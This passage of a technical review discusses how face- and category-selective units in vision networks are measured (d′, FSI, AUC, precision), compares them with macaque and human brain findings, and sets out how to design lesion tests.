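The baseline can also complicate comparisons between networks. In *Category-Selective Neurons in Deep Networks*, Lu and Wang (2025) compared a ResNet-50 trained on image classes with a similar network from CLIP, which was trained to match images with text. Using t-tests against five other categories, they found more selective units in CLIP's last convolutional layer (5.98% against 0.81% for scenes, for example). But in many layers, a ratio similar to the FSI was higher for the ResNet-50's selective units, and they conclude that CLIP's units are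 less sharply tuned. They may be right, but higher baseline activations in CLIP would also lower the ratio, even if its units separated the categories equally well. Calculating d′ for the same units would help distinguish these explanations.

### AlexNet's butterfly unit

Gale and colleagues asked whether units with high selectivity scores should be called object detectors. They recorded 5,210 units from the last three hidden layers of AlexNet, using the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. In the last feature layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units they tested had a class selectivity index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. The two measures correlated at only 0.38 across units. The hidden unit with the highest index, 0.94, had only 11 images of its preferred class among the 100 images that activated it most.

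The paper's main example is a unit that scored highly on both measures. Its index was 0.92, and 59 of its 60 most activating images showed monarch butterflies. But the full set contained 1,241 monarch images, so the top 60 included only about 5% of them, and 72 didn't activate the unit at all. No unit in the sample came close to separating a class completely. The best one ranked 8% of its class (also monarchs) above every image of anything else, slightly less than the 10% of faces that unit C ranks above all non-face images.

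A lower cut-off includes more monarch butterflies but also includes other images. Gale and colleagues also used the cut-off that maximised *informedness*, which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. The butterfly unit's informedness was high, at 0.82, yet they report that over 99% of the images above this cut-off were not monarchs.

These two figures are less contradictory than they look, because there were about 580 other images for every monarch. Gale and colleagues call the 99% a false-alarm rate, but in signal detection theory that term means the share of non-monarchs above the cut-off. That share was at most about 12%, since the 72 silent images limit the hit rate to 94% and the hit rate was 0.82 higher than the false-alarm rate. But 12% of the 720,000 non-monarchs is about 86,000 images, compared with fewer than 1,200 monarchs above the cut-off. In a test set with equal numbers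 of monarchs and other images, at least 88% of the images above the same cut-off would be monarchs.

Whether the unit is a good detector therefore depends on how common butterflies are. d′ and AUC don't depend on how common the class is, as long as the mix of comparison images stays the same. This makes them suitable for measuring a preference, but they can greatly overstate how well a unit would pick out a rare class.

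Gale and colleagues also examined supposed bus detectors in two other classifiers, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. Earlier researchers had identified these channels with Network Dissection, which measures how well the active part of a channel overlaps with an object's labelled pixels. One of the two highest-scoring bus channels in VGG-16 was active for 99% of bus images, but also for 64% of the others. Buses made up 45% of the 100 images that activated it most, which is 150 times the share expected by chance, since the dataset had 300 buses among 100,000 images. Its mean activation was 132 for buses and 16 for everything else. The channel clearly responds more strongly to buses, but a system that reported a bus whenever the channel was active would usually be wrong. Gale and colleagues accept that how selective a unit must be to count as a "detector" is partly a matter of terminology.

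### Tests with deliberately wrong labels

A useful measure should also give a lower score when the category is wrong. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, checked 18 measures for this on units from vision and language models. They took the category that best described each unit and changed its labels in two ways. One test removed the label at random from half of the images that had it, such as half of the dcog images for a dog category. The other added the label to random images until twice as many had it. A measure passed if its score fell for more than 90% of units in both tests.

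The table gives the share of units whose score fell in their experiments. The names here are the ones used above. (Oikarinen and colleagues call precision among the top images "recall" and the AUC "inverse AUC".)

| Measure | Half the labels removed | Labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Precision among top images | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| Difference between means | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Correlation of activation with label | 99.4% | 99.9% |

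Precision can't fall when more images are given a label, because the top images that already had it keep it. So a unit that responds only to dogs would score just as well for "animals". The AUC and the difference between means fail to show when a label is too narrow. If 1% of the images are dogs and half of the dogs lose their label, the unlabelled dogs make up only about 0.5% of the comparison images, too few to change the score much.

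Oikarinen and colleagues didn't test d′, but it probably shares the AUC's weakness. Suppose faces made up 1% of unit D's images. Removing half of the face labels would lower its d′ only from 1.25 to 1.24, while its correlation with the label would fall from 0.12 to 0.09. d′ is much more sensitive to labels that are too broad, and doubling the number of face labels would cut it to 0.57. Labels that are too narrow also lower d′ much more in a balanced image set. If a third of the images were faces, removing half of the labels would lower unit D's d′ to 0.94. A high d′ for a rare category is therefore weak evidence that the unit's preference is limited to that category.

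### Four measures on one network

Lado and Dobs compared d′ with three other measures on their network for faces and objects, a VGG-16. They chose this network because it has a set of channels whose removal mainly impairs face recognition. They recorded activations after the ReLU in five of its 13 convolutional layers, using a standard localiser, and applied four criteria for face selectivity:

- an FSI above 0.3
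- a d′ above 0.65
- a rank-sum test showing a preference for faces over all other classes, at p < 0.001
- t-tests of faces against each of several other categories, all significant after correction for the false discovery rate

For single units, the FSI classified up to 20% of a layer as face-selective, while d′ and the two tests never classified more than 3%. For whole channels, d′ was the most lenient of the four measures, at 35%. Only the FSI showed a clear increase in selectivity with depth. A researcher's conclusions about how common face selectivity is, and where in the network it develops, could therefore depend on which measure they used.

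Averaging reduces spread, which probably explains part of the difference between units and channels. Suppose each unit in a channel has an activation of 10 for 10% of faces and 5% of other images, and 0 for the rest. Each unit's FSI is 0.33, enough to pass, but its d′ is only 0.19. Averaging the channel over its positions shrinks the standard deviations but doesn't change either mean, so the FSI stays at 0.33. If the positions together varied like 20 independent units, d′ would rise to 0.85 and the channel would pass the d′ criterion too. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because Lado and Dobs found even more selective channels when they summarised each one by its maximum or by the root of its summed squares.

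They then compared each measure's ranking of the channels in the last convolutional layer with a ranking based on lesioning, which sets channels to zero to measure how much the network depends on them. The FSI's ranking was closest to the lesion ranking, with a rank correlation of −0.29. The other three measures gave rankings similar to one another but different from both the FSI ranking and the lesion ranking.

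Lado and Dobs don't explain the minus sign, but it could result from the way they numbered the ranks. If the most important channel is number 1, a measure that gives important channels high scores will have a negative correlation with the rank numbers. Their description of the FSI as the closest match fits this reading. Read literally, the sign would mean that channels with a higher FSI tended to matter less. Either way, the relationship is weak, since a correlation of 0.29 means one ranking accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the other.

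Lado and Dobs also trained linear classifiers to tell 100 people apart, with ten photographs of each. Each classifier used the activations of 96 channels selected by one of the four measures. Accuracy was very similar for all four, which suggests that the choice of measure matters little for finding channels that carry information about identity. However, they report no comparison with 96 randomly chosen channels, so the result doesn't show that selecting for faces helped. In addition, the four measures score how well a channel separates faces from objects, which is a different task from telling one face from another.

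From the seventh convolutional layer onward, the measures agreed with one another more in a trained network than in the same network before training. Agreement also increased with depth in the trained network. This would be expected if training produces preferences large enough to show up on any reasonable measure. The study, a short conference paper, covers one architecture and one category, and Lado and Dobs call for tests on others.

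### Choosing measures for a study

| Question | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| How far apart are the unit's responses to the category and to other images, relative to their spread? | d′ |
| How often does a target image activate the unit more than another image? | AUC |
| Could the preference be due to chance? | t-test, rank-sum test or permutation test |
| How many times as strong is the average response? | FSI, for activations that are never negative |
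| What do the unit's strongest activations have in common? | Precision among the top images |
| Could the unit pick out the category in realistic conditions? | Hit rate and precision at a stated cut-off, with the category at its usual frequency |

Even a study that addresses only one of these questions should report at least two measures, because no single number distinguishes a unit like C from one that responds slightly more to every face. *FearCaut-Qwen* ranks neurons by four measures for this reason and treats disagreement between them as informative. The second measure should differ in kind from the first. A t-test is a poor complement to d′ because both use the same means and variances, and Lado and Dobs found that they produced similar rankings.

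d′ and the FSI make a better pair for activations after a ReLU. If a unit has a low d′ and an FSI near 1, the next step is to look at the few images that activate it, which may turn out to be a subset such as faces in profile. If it has a high d′ and an FSI near zero, a histogram will show whether it has a small but consistent preference on top of a high baseline, as unit D does. For activations that can be negative, the AUC or average precision can take the place of the FSI.

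## Whether a high score shows that a unit represents the category

Even if a unit has a d′ of 2 for faces and scores similarly on new images, it may not encode "face". Any visual feature that is more common in the test faces than in the comparison images could produce the same score.

The feature does not have to be much more common. Take a unit that outputs 1 if an image contains a round outline and 0 if it doesn't. If a share p of the faces and a share q of the comparison images have a round outline, the group means are p and q, the variances are p(1 − p) and q(1 − q), and

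d′ = (p − q) / √((p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / 2)

A unit that responds equally to every round outline, and to nothing else, can have a high d′ for faces, even though it would respond to a dinner plate exactly as it does to a face with a round outline. If two thirds of the faces and one third of the other images contain round outlines, the unit's d′ is 0.71, which is above the 0.65 cut-off from macaque recordings. If the proportions are 90% and 10%, its d′ is 2.67.

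In one sense every unit in a classifier responds to visual features, because the network receives only pixels. It still makes sense to say that a unit represents faces if its activation depends on whether the image shows a face, even when a face lacks some of the usual features or another object has them. Such a unit would respond to a face in profile or half hidden by a scarf, but not to an electrical socket with two "eyes" and a "mouth". A localiser contains few images like these, so a high d′ alone can't show that a unit represents the category.

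### Where the photographs come from

A unit can also get a high face score by responding to a feature that isn't part of the face. Lu and colleagues took their face images from VGG-Face, a face-recognition dataset, and all the images they compared them with from ecoset. If the face photographs were more tightly framed or more heavily compressed, a unit sensitive to framing or compression would get a high face score. The networks had also trained on ecoset, so the faces were the only test images from an unfamiliar source. Nothing in the paper suggests that these differences explain the face-selective regions, but the design can't rule it out.

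Swapping the sources would. Imagine that unit E responds to anything from the face collection, and unit F responds to faces from anywhere. Both have a standard deviation of 0.5 within each kind of image, and these mean activations:

| Images | Unit E | Unit F |
|---|---|---|
| Faces from the face collection | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Other images from ecoset | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Faces from ecoset | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Other images from the face collection | 2.0 | 1.0 |

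The original design uses only the first two rows, where both units have a d′ of 2.0. In the last two rows, unit F still scores 2.0 but unit E scores −2.0. The experimenter could make the images for the last two rows by cropping ecoset photographs that include people down to the faces, and cropping the face photographs down to clothing or background. All the images, including the original ones, should go through the same cropping and resizing, or the processing becomes a new confound.

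The alternative is to match the sources by taking both the faces and the other images from the same collection. Within either collection, unit E's face d′ is 0 and unit F's is 2.0. Matching is usually easier than swapping, but it doesn't equalise framing, since a face often fills less of the picture in an ordinary snapshot than in a portrait.

Some units in these networks prefer places to tools. A difference in image source can't explain this preference, because both sets of images came from ecoset. A difference in framing still could, if the tools tend to be single objects near the centre of the image and the places fill the whole image. Testing the units on close-ups of buildings and photographs of cluttered desks would help to show whether framing explains the preference.

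### Face-selective units in untrained networks

Selective units can appear even in an untrained network tested with carefully matched images. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* used greyscale images of faces, scrambled faces and four kinds of object, with similar luminance, contrast, size and position. In its randomly initialised AlexNet, roughly 250 units in the fifth convolutional layer were face-selective. They made up about 0.6% of that layer, compared with 0.008% in the first. On average, their face-selectivity index (FSI) was similar to that of macaque face cells.

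These units responded no more strongly to faces cut into small, rearranged patches than to ordinary objects. The same was true of "texforms", which preserve the texture of a face but not its overall form. The units were therefore not simply responding to eyes or skin texture. They also preferred faces in four sets of new images, including computer-generated ones. The study concludes that the units are selective for whole faces.

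Even so, this network had never learned to associate faces with one another or with a label. A preference for faces that carries over to new faces can apparently arise from the architecture and the structure of the images. A high d′ in a trained network is therefore evidence that the network has learned the category only if the same architecture scores much lower before training.

The study also searched for each unit's preferred image in two ways. The first was to show the unit 2,500 images of bright and dark blobs, add them up in proportion to the unit's response, and repeat the process starting from the result. The second was to use XDream, an algorithm that searches for images that strongly activate a chosen unit or neuron. Both methods produced face-like arrangements. The blob images are more convincing evidence because XDream's image generator was trained on photographs, which could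 account for some of the resemblance.

Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*, searched 35 networks with a standard human localiser and found robust category-selective units in all the trained networks but none of the untrained ones. This appears to conflict with the earlier AlexNet study, but both results could be right. The AlexNet study did not correct for the number of units, and the few it found might not qualify as robust under a stricter criterion. In that case, some face preference can arise without training, but training is necessary for a preference that is strong or common.

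### Images that activate face neurons but don't look like faces

Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022) also used XDream in an experiment on macaque neurons, reported in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*. A generative network produced a set of images, the experimenters recorded how strongly a neuron fired to each one, and the algorithm used those responses to produce the next set. The images did not have to show realistic objects. After many rounds, the images evolved for face neurons made them fire about as strongly as photographs of faces did. One neuron fired on average 26 spikes per second above its background rate for human faces and 64 for its evolved images.

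Bardon and colleagues then showed people online 39 images evolved for face neurons and 47 evolved for neurons that didn't prefer faces, and asked them what they saw. In two of the six experiments, the researchers asked directly about faces.

| Images | Answered that there was a face | Mean "faceness" rating, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Face photographs | 94% | 4.9 |
| Faces redrawn in the generator's style | 84% | 3.1 |
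| Evolved for face neurons | 19% | 1.6 |
| Evolved for other neurons | 11% | 1.4 |
| Photographs of objects | 5% | 1.2 |

The two experiments used different sets of object photographs. The second row controls for image source. The generator can't produce realistic photographs, but people still recognised most of the faces it redrew, so its style doesn't explain the low figures for the evolved images.

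The evolved images somewhat resembled faces. In another experiment, people chose from five category labels. When "face" was one of them, they picked it for 44% of the images from face neurons and 27% of those from other neurons, compared with 20% expected by chance. The neurons seem to be tuned to something correlated with faces. Bardon and colleagues conclude that "face neurons" respond to visual features rather than to the concept of a face.

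Their standard is demanding, though, because they argue that a neuron selective for the concept should respond exclusively to faces. Searching for images that maximise one neuron's response is a way to find its mistakes, and even good detectors make mistakes. It is fairly easy to synthesise an image that gets a high class score from an image classifier but looks like nothing in particular to a person, yet the classifier may still be right about nearly every ordinary photograph. The evolved images refute the claim that these neurons respond strongly only to faces, but they don't show that the neurons are poor guides to whether a natural photograph contains a face.

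The experiment compared monkey neurons with human judgements, and a macaque might see the images differently. That caveat doesn't apply to a classifier that learned from human labels, since the human category is the one at issue. Another of the experiment's caveats does apply to a network. A population of units may encode the category even if no single unit represents it.

Objects with illusory faces are a milder test because the images are ordinary photographs. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* used 200 of them, which people had rated from 0 ("cannot see a face") to 10 ("easily see a face"). The face cells responded more strongly to these objects than to matched ones, but the ratings explained almost none of the variance in the cells' responses to the 200 images, about 0% at sites in the central inferotemporal cortex and 2% at sites further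 forward. Combining all the sites in each region to predict the ratings explained only 2.5% and 6.7% of the variance, although the data were reliable enough to allow 61% and 78%.

Cutting the pictures into quadrants and shuffling them made it much harder for people to see a face, but the cells kept their preference for objects with illusory faces. That preference came mainly from the quadrants with the illusory "eyes", which are just object parts when seen alone. So a cell can prefer faces to objects, and objects with illusory faces to objects without, and still respond to something other than what makes people see a face. The same could be true of a classifier unit with these two preferences.

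Recordings from inside the human brain suggest that responses to real faces and face-like objects differ in degree. In *The neural basis of face pareidolia with human intracerebral recordings*, most electrode contacts that responded more strongly to face-like objects than to other objects also responded more strongly to real faces, but the responses to face-like objects were much smaller.

*The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* reports that face-selective neurons in two macaques responded to the part of a scene where the body suggested a face should be, even when something else was there. The neurons may carry information about faces beyond facial features, or a body may be one of the features they respond to. A classifier unit might learn the same association from photographs of people, and d′ for faces against places and tools would not reveal it, because none of those categories consists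 of bodies.

### Preferred directions

In *The neural code for “face cells” is not face-specific*, Vinken, Prince and colleagues propose that each face cell is tuned to a direction in a general space of objects, rather than to faces as such. They measured how cells in and around macaque face patches responded to hundreds of objects that weren't faces. The responses were graded, and their pattern predicted how face-selective each cell was. Colour and simple shape could not account for this, but the features of deep networks trained on general objects could.

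A little geometry shows what this means for d′. Describe every image by a list of feature values, **f**, and suppose that a unit's response is a weighted sum of them:

r = **c** · **f**

The weights **c** are the unit's *preferred axis*, the direction in which an image has to change for the response to rise fastest. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every feature vary independently within each group of images with a standard deviation of 1, and let the average face lie a distance Δ from the average comparison image. If θ is the angle between the preferred axis and the line joining those two averages, the mean responses differ by |**c**| Δ cos θ. The standard deviation of the response is |**c**|. Dividing one by the other gives

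d′ = Δ cos θ

With Δ = 3, a unit whose axis points straight from objects to faces scores 3.0. A unit whose axis is 60° off still scores 1.5, though only a quarter of its variation within each group (cos² 60°) comes from the direction that separates faces from objects, and the rest comes from features unrelated to that difference. An axis can be up to about 77° off and still score 0.65. A fairly high d′ is therefore weak evidence of which direction a unit is tuned to.

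The same picture suggests why random networks contain face-selective units. If the space has 60 dimensions and the axes are random, about 5% of them will give a d′ above 0.65 for faces. Real features are neither independent nor equally variable, so the 5% figure is only illustrative. But with enough units, some will point roughly towards faces by chance, and they will still respond more strongly to faces in new images because the alignment is real.

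The findings of Vinken and colleagues imply that the responses of a classifier's face unit to places and tools contain information about its tuning, but d′ reduces those responses to a mean and a variance.

### The case for the category

The best evidence on the other side comes from brain regions. In *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity*, Ratan Murty, Bashivan and colleagues (2021) looked for images that would refute the claim that the fusiform face area prefers faces, along with similar claims about a place region and a body region. They scanned four people, showing each person 185 photographs at least 20 times each. They modelled each region's average response as a weighted sum of the activations in one layer of a ResNet-50. The predicted and measured responses had an average correlation of 0.82 for new images and a person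 whose data the model had not used.

A model like this can evaluate far more images than a person could view in a scanner. Ratan Murty and colleagues screened about 3.5 million images and also synthesised new ones. For each region, the images with the highest predicted responses all clearly belonged to the expected category.

A large screen can find rare exceptions that a small one would probably miss. If one in 10,000 non-face images activated a region as strongly as a face, a localiser with 1,000 comparison images would have about a 90% chance of containing none of them, while a collection of 3.5 million would contain about 350. However, the screen ranks predicted responses, so it would miss images whose effect on the brain depends on features that ResNet-50 lacks.

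This can be reconciled with the experiments with evolved images, because those tested single neurons, while the screen tested averages over whole regions. In the geometric example, suppose 100 units are each 60° off the face direction, with the rest of their tuning pointing in random directions. Each unit has a d′ of 1.5. Averaging them preserves the face component, which is the same in every unit, and mostly cancels the random parts. The average has an axis only about 10° off the face direction and a d′ of almost 3.0. A region's response can therefore follow the category much more closely than any of its neurons does.

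This is encouraging evidence that classifiers represent faces, but it doesn't show that single units do. The model of the face region was itself a weighted sum of activations in a ResNet-50, and the best-performing networks had trained on broad sets of photographs rather than on faces alone. If a weighted sum of a layer's activations can rank faces above everything else in a collection of millions of images, the layer contains enough information to distinguish faces, even if no single unit does.

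The brain regions' responses also differed among images within a category, and the model predicted these differences, so the regions did not simply signal whether the category was present. When people sorted the 185 images by how well they represented faces, places or bodies, their judgements correlated at 0.64 with the measured responses, while the model's predictions correlated at 0.82.

Shi and colleagues found a different kind of evidence for face-specific coding in single cells. They showed macaques 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects, and described the images using 60 features derived from AlexNet. For each cell, they estimated one preferred axis from its responses to objects and another from its responses to faces. A cell with a single general code should have the same axis for both. Over the whole response, the two axes were essentially uncorrelated.

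Repeating the analysis in 20-millisecond windows showed why. Between about 50 and 100 milliseconds after an image appeared, a cell's two axes were aligned and pointed towards faces, as the general account predicts. After about 100 milliseconds the face axis changed. In 62% of the cells in the middle face patch it clearly reversed direction in the two main dimensions of the space, and the cells became tuned to finer differences between faces. None of this happened for other objects. In The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026), Shahab Bakhtiari, who wasn't involved, suggests that the rival theories had been describing different moments of the same response. Johannes Fahrenfort, also an outside researcher, doubts that the switch is necessarily from detecting faces to telling them apart. It might instead reflect a change in how the image is organised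 perceptually, or in conscious experience.

A feedforward classifier has no second phase, because each unit has only one activation per image. Shi and colleagues ran the same analysis on AlexNet units, which have a single axis in this feature space by construction, and found that their face and object axes were correlated. A face-selective unit in such a network is at best comparable to a face cell in its first 50 milliseconds or so of activity, when the cell uses the same code for faces and objects. The later, face-specific code is good evidence about macaques, but it does not support the claim that a high-scoring classifier unit represents faces. A recurrent network, whose activations change over several steps, might be a fairer comparison.

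### Selective units in networks and in people

Two conference presentations from May 2026 directly compared networks with human brain scans, and both found that selectivity in networks is somewhat different in kind from that in the human brain.

Dipani and Ratan Murty used the localiser to find selective units, then compared them with nine category-selective brain regions on 515 natural photographs. Across eight people, a region's average response to the photographs had a median correlation of 0.71 from one person to another. The median correlation between the networks' units and the brain regions was 0.56. For the detailed pattern of activity within a region, the median correlation was 0.47 between people and 0.21 between the units and the brain regions.

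The specific mismatches are more informative than the correlations. The human face region responds about equally to human and animal faces, the place region responds less to scenes with people in them, and the body region is only weakly sensitive to clothing. The networks' units reproduced none of these patterns, even though they had passed the same kind of localiser that defines the regions in people. A unit and a brain region can therefore both be "face-selective" by the same contrast and still respond differently to images outside it.

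van Dyck and Dobs (2026), in *Feature-based principles of category selectivity in human visual cortex*, asked what makes a category likely to evoke selective responses in the first place. They used scans of three people who had viewed images from hundreds of object categories, and a selectivity measure based on how sparsely a category engages a set of features, so their scores are not d′. They then tried to predict each category's selectivity from properties that people use when judging objects. In the human inferotemporal cortex, a small number of mostly semantic properties was enough. In the networks, the best predictors were a larger number of mostly visual ones.

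This result is consistent with the worry that a network unit's high score often reflects how distinctive a category looks. However, the result is about categories and provides little information about any particular unit. "Mostly visual" also allows for exceptions.

### Tests that go beyond d-prime

The easiest test to carry out on a network is to screen a unit with a wide range of images. Screening a brain region this way requires a model to predict its responses, but an experimenter can run a million photographs through a network and record the unit's actual activations. The first thing to look for is non-face images that activate the unit more than the average face does.

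Inspecting only the images that activate a unit most is a mistake, and it made AlexNet's butterfly unit look far more exclusive than it was. A better procedure is to divide the range of activations into bands, draw perhaps 50 images at random from each, and have someone label them without knowing which band they came from. This gives a curve of the share of faces against activation. The image collection should also be varied. Vinken and colleagues took a step toward this in their 2025 macaque study by calculating the face d′ from 700 natural scenes, most of which did not feature prominent faces.

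Synthesised images can reveal that a unit prefers features missing from the available photographs. In a network, the experimenter can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit, change the image to increase the unit's response, and repeat. Without constraints this often produces high-frequency noise, so experimenters commonly search the images that a generative network can produce instead, as XDream does. They then need to control for the generator's style, as Bardon and colleagues did by redrawing ordinary faces with the same generator. They also need to synthesise images for unselective units as a comparison. If 19% of viewers see a face in a face unit's images, this is stronger evidence that the unit prefers faces when the figure for unselective units is 1% than when it is 11%.

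Feature-matched controls test explanations the experimenter already has in mind. The comparison images could be texforms of the same faces if a unit might respond to facial texture, or faces with the parts rearranged if it might respond to eyes. d′ works well with these matched images as the comparison set. If a unit scores 2.0 for faces against objects but 0.2 for faces against rearranged faces, its preference depends mostly on parts that the rearrangement leaves intact.

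The opposite control, which is just as useful but less common, uses faces that lack the usual features, such as profiles, line drawings and faces behind sunglasses. A unit that represents the category should still respond more strongly to these than to objects. No set of controls is complete, because researchers can match images only on the features they think of.

The remaining evidence comes from the comparison categories. *Rethinking category-selectivity in human visual cortex* (Ritchie, Wardle and colleagues, 2024) shows that a two-group contrast can make a continuous range of responses look like a categorical difference. In data from a face-selective region in three people, nine face-related concepts evoked a larger average response than nine objects. However, the responses to all 720 concepts in the dataset formed a single skewed distribution, with no gap between faces and everything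 else.

The equivalent for a network is a histogram of a unit's mean activation to each of several hundred categories. Two separate humps, with only faces in the upper one, would be a reason to think that the unit distinguishes faces from other categories. Unit B, which responds equally to faces and tools, would not meet this condition. A continuous slope suggests that the unit responds to a graded feature, and the categories just below faces hint at what that feature is. Clocks, plates and oranges would point to roundness, while dogs and monkeys would point to something closer to a face.

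An experimenter can test whether properties such as roundness explain a unit's preference for faces by fitting a model that predicts the unit's activations from people's ratings of those properties. The model is fitted to non-face images only, then used to predict the unit's activations to faces. The activations of the layer below are unsuitable as predictors because the unit is a weighted sum of them, apart from the nonlinearity, so they would predict almost any unit well. If the ratings accurately predict the unit's mean response to faces, the rated properties may fully explain its preference. If the actual response is far higher than predicted, the unit is responding to something in faces that the ratings leave out.

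## Whether the network relies on its selective units

The d′ formula contains only a unit's activations and not the weights that later layers apply to them, so a high face d′ can't show that the network uses the unit to recognise faces. Researchers who report a high face d′ often draw that conclusion anyway.

### Multiplying by the readout weight

For a unit in the last feature layer, the experimenter can look at the weights directly. A class score is a weighted sum of that layer's activations plus a constant. On average, the score is higher for target images than for comparison images, and each unit's contribution to that gap is

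contribution = (target mean − comparison mean) × readout weight

Suppose "face" is one of a network's trained classes. Unit A has a d′ of 1.20 and a readout weight of 0.02 to that class. Unit G has a much lower d′ but a larger weight.

| | Unit A | Unit G |
|---|---|---|
| d′ for faces | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| Difference in mean activation | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Readout weight to "face" | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Contribution to the face score | 0.02 | 0.30 |

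Unit A has three times the d′ of unit G but changes the face score by only a fifteenth as much. Unit G adds 0.30 to the score, which multiplies the odds of "face" against any other class by 1.35, while unit A adds 0.02, which multiplies them by 1.02. The contributions of all the units add up exactly to the gap in the average score, so if that gap were 6.0, unit G would account for 5% of it and unit A for 0.3%. Unlike the raw difference in activation, the product doesn't depend on the arbitrary scale of a unit's activations.

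The useful measure is a unit's weight to the class minus its weight to a rival class, or minus its average weight across classes, because only differences between class scores affect the network's answer. If unit G had a weight of 0.60 to both "face" and "dog", it would raise both scores equally and wouldn't help the network separate faces from dogs.

A unit can also help with a category that it responds to weakly. Unit A's mean activation is 0.8 lower for places than for other images. With a weight of −0.5 to a place class, it would contribute −0.8 × −0.5 = +0.40 to the gap in that class's score between place images and other images. A face unit could then matter more for recognising places than for recognising faces.

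Near-zero weights like unit A's can be very common. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* trained a readout on an AlexNet that had learned without labels, with a penalty on the size of the readout's weights. About 85% of the weights were smaller than 0.001, compared with about 5% without the penalty, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. A readout can therefore give most units near-zero weight for any given class with almost no loss of accuracy.

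Calculating the units' contributions requires the activations that the readout receives, which in the networks of Lu and colleagues are the values after layer normalisation. It also requires at least one trained class for the category. Those networks have ten classes for places, so the experimenter can average the contributions over them, but they have no classes for the ten people in the face photographs.

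The product works only for the last feature layer, because a unit in an earlier layer affects the class scores through other units and their nonlinearities. It also doesn't show what would happen without the unit, since the remaining units might be enough to classify the image correctly. Lesioning the unit addresses both limits.

### Designing a lesion test

In outline, a lesion test needs two sets of images and a set of control lesions:

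```
units  = select(network, localiser_images)
before = accuracy_per_class(network, test_images)
after  = accuracy_per_class(lesion(network, units), test_images)

for s in range(100):
    others     = matched_random(units)     # same layer, number and output size
    control[s] = accuracy_per_class(lesion(network, others), test_images)
```

The test images must not have been used to select the units, because reusing them would introduce selection bias. Accuracy must be measured separately for each class, since the claim is that the units matter for one category in particular. If removing the face-selective units lowers accuracy on faces and objects by 30 points each, this shows that the network relied on those units, but not that they matter particularly for faces.

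The random lesions show how much damage to expect from removing any similar units. The control units should match the selected ones in activation size as well as number, because zeroing a unit with an average activation of 10 usually takes more away from the next layer than zeroing one with an average of 0.1, regardless of which categories the units respond to most. Since the scale of activations is arbitrary, a better match uses the mean activation multiplied by the overall size of the unit's outgoing weights. For each selected unit, the experimenter can draw a control at random from unselected units in the same layer whose product is within, say, 10% of the selected unit's.

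Even with good controls, a larger drop in performance on faces might only mean that face recognition is easier to disrupt. The usual safeguard is to lesion the object units as well. If removing face units mainly impairs face recognition and removing object units mainly impairs object recognition, a difference in how easily the two tasks are disrupted can't explain both results.

The network should not train further between the lesion and the test. If only the readout is retrained, the experiment measures whether the surviving units carry enough information to recognise faces, rather than whether the original network was using the missing units.

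### Choosing a replacement value

A lesion replaces a unit's activation with a fixed value, and zero is not always a neutral choice. Unit D's activations average 10.5 for faces and 10.0 for other images, with a standard deviation of 0.4, so they are never close to zero. If the unit's weight to the face class were 0.1, setting its activation to zero would lower the face score by about 1.05 for faces and 1.00 for other images. Only the 0.05 difference comes from the unit's selectivity for faces. The rest is a constant, and training adjusted the other weights to it, so removing it could cause errors unrelated to faces.

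Fixing unit D at its overall mean of 10.17 would remove the preference and keep the constant. The mean is a worse choice for unit C, which is always either 0 or 10 and never its mean of 0.33. Morcos and colleagues compared the two methods on convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that setting channels to their means did more damage than setting them to zero, so they used zero from then on. Zero makes sense for units that are silent most of the time, but this comparison doesn't show which method is better for units like D.

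A shuffled lesion replaces the unit's activation with the one it had for a different image, chosen at random. Every value is then one the unit produces, but it no longer depends on the current image. If the zero, mean and shuffled lesions all harm the same classes, the choice of replacement is unlikely to explain the damage.

How the experimenter silences a unit can also affect the result. Setting the unit's incoming weights and bias to zero gives an activation of zero in a plain ReLU network. With *batch normalisation*, which rescales each channel using averages collected during training, the same change can leave the activation at a nonzero constant, so overwriting the activation itself is safer.

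### Overall accuracy and single classes

Morcos and colleagues lesioned three networks one unit at a time, treating a whole convolutional channel as a unit, and compared the increase in loss over all test images with the unit's class selectivity index. In a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation was 0.095, so the more selective units were barely more important. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, meaning that lesioning more selective channels tended to do less harm. Nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, selective channels were no more important than others. Mutual information did not predict a unit's importance any better than selectivity did.

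Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that small changes in overall accuracy can hide large losses in particular classes. One channel in the fifth convolutional layer of their AlexNet, trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and by 15% for bedrooms. If those are percentage points, the two classes account for about half of the overall drop, since (23 + 15)/365 is about 0.10. Removing a waterfall channel lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50%. For more than half of the channels in that layer, removal lowered accuracy by over 10% for at least one class, but no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1%.

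Both results can be true of the same network. In a network with 1,000 equally common classes, one unit might add 20 percentage points of accuracy to a single class, while another adds 0.1 points to every class. Removing the first would lower overall accuracy by 0.02 points, and removing the second would lower it by 0.1. The unselective unit therefore matters five times as much to overall accuracy, even though one class depends heavily on the selective unit.

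This can't be the whole explanation for Morcos and colleagues' results, though, because CIFAR-10 has only ten classes. If lesioning a unit lowered accuracy on one class by 20 points, overall accuracy would fall by 2 points, which is easy to detect. Batch normalisation may be part of the explanation. Morcos and colleagues used it in their convolutional networks and found that it made channels less class-selective. Zhou and colleagues' original AlexNet didn't have it, and when they added it, lesioning a single unit did less damage to the worst-affected class.

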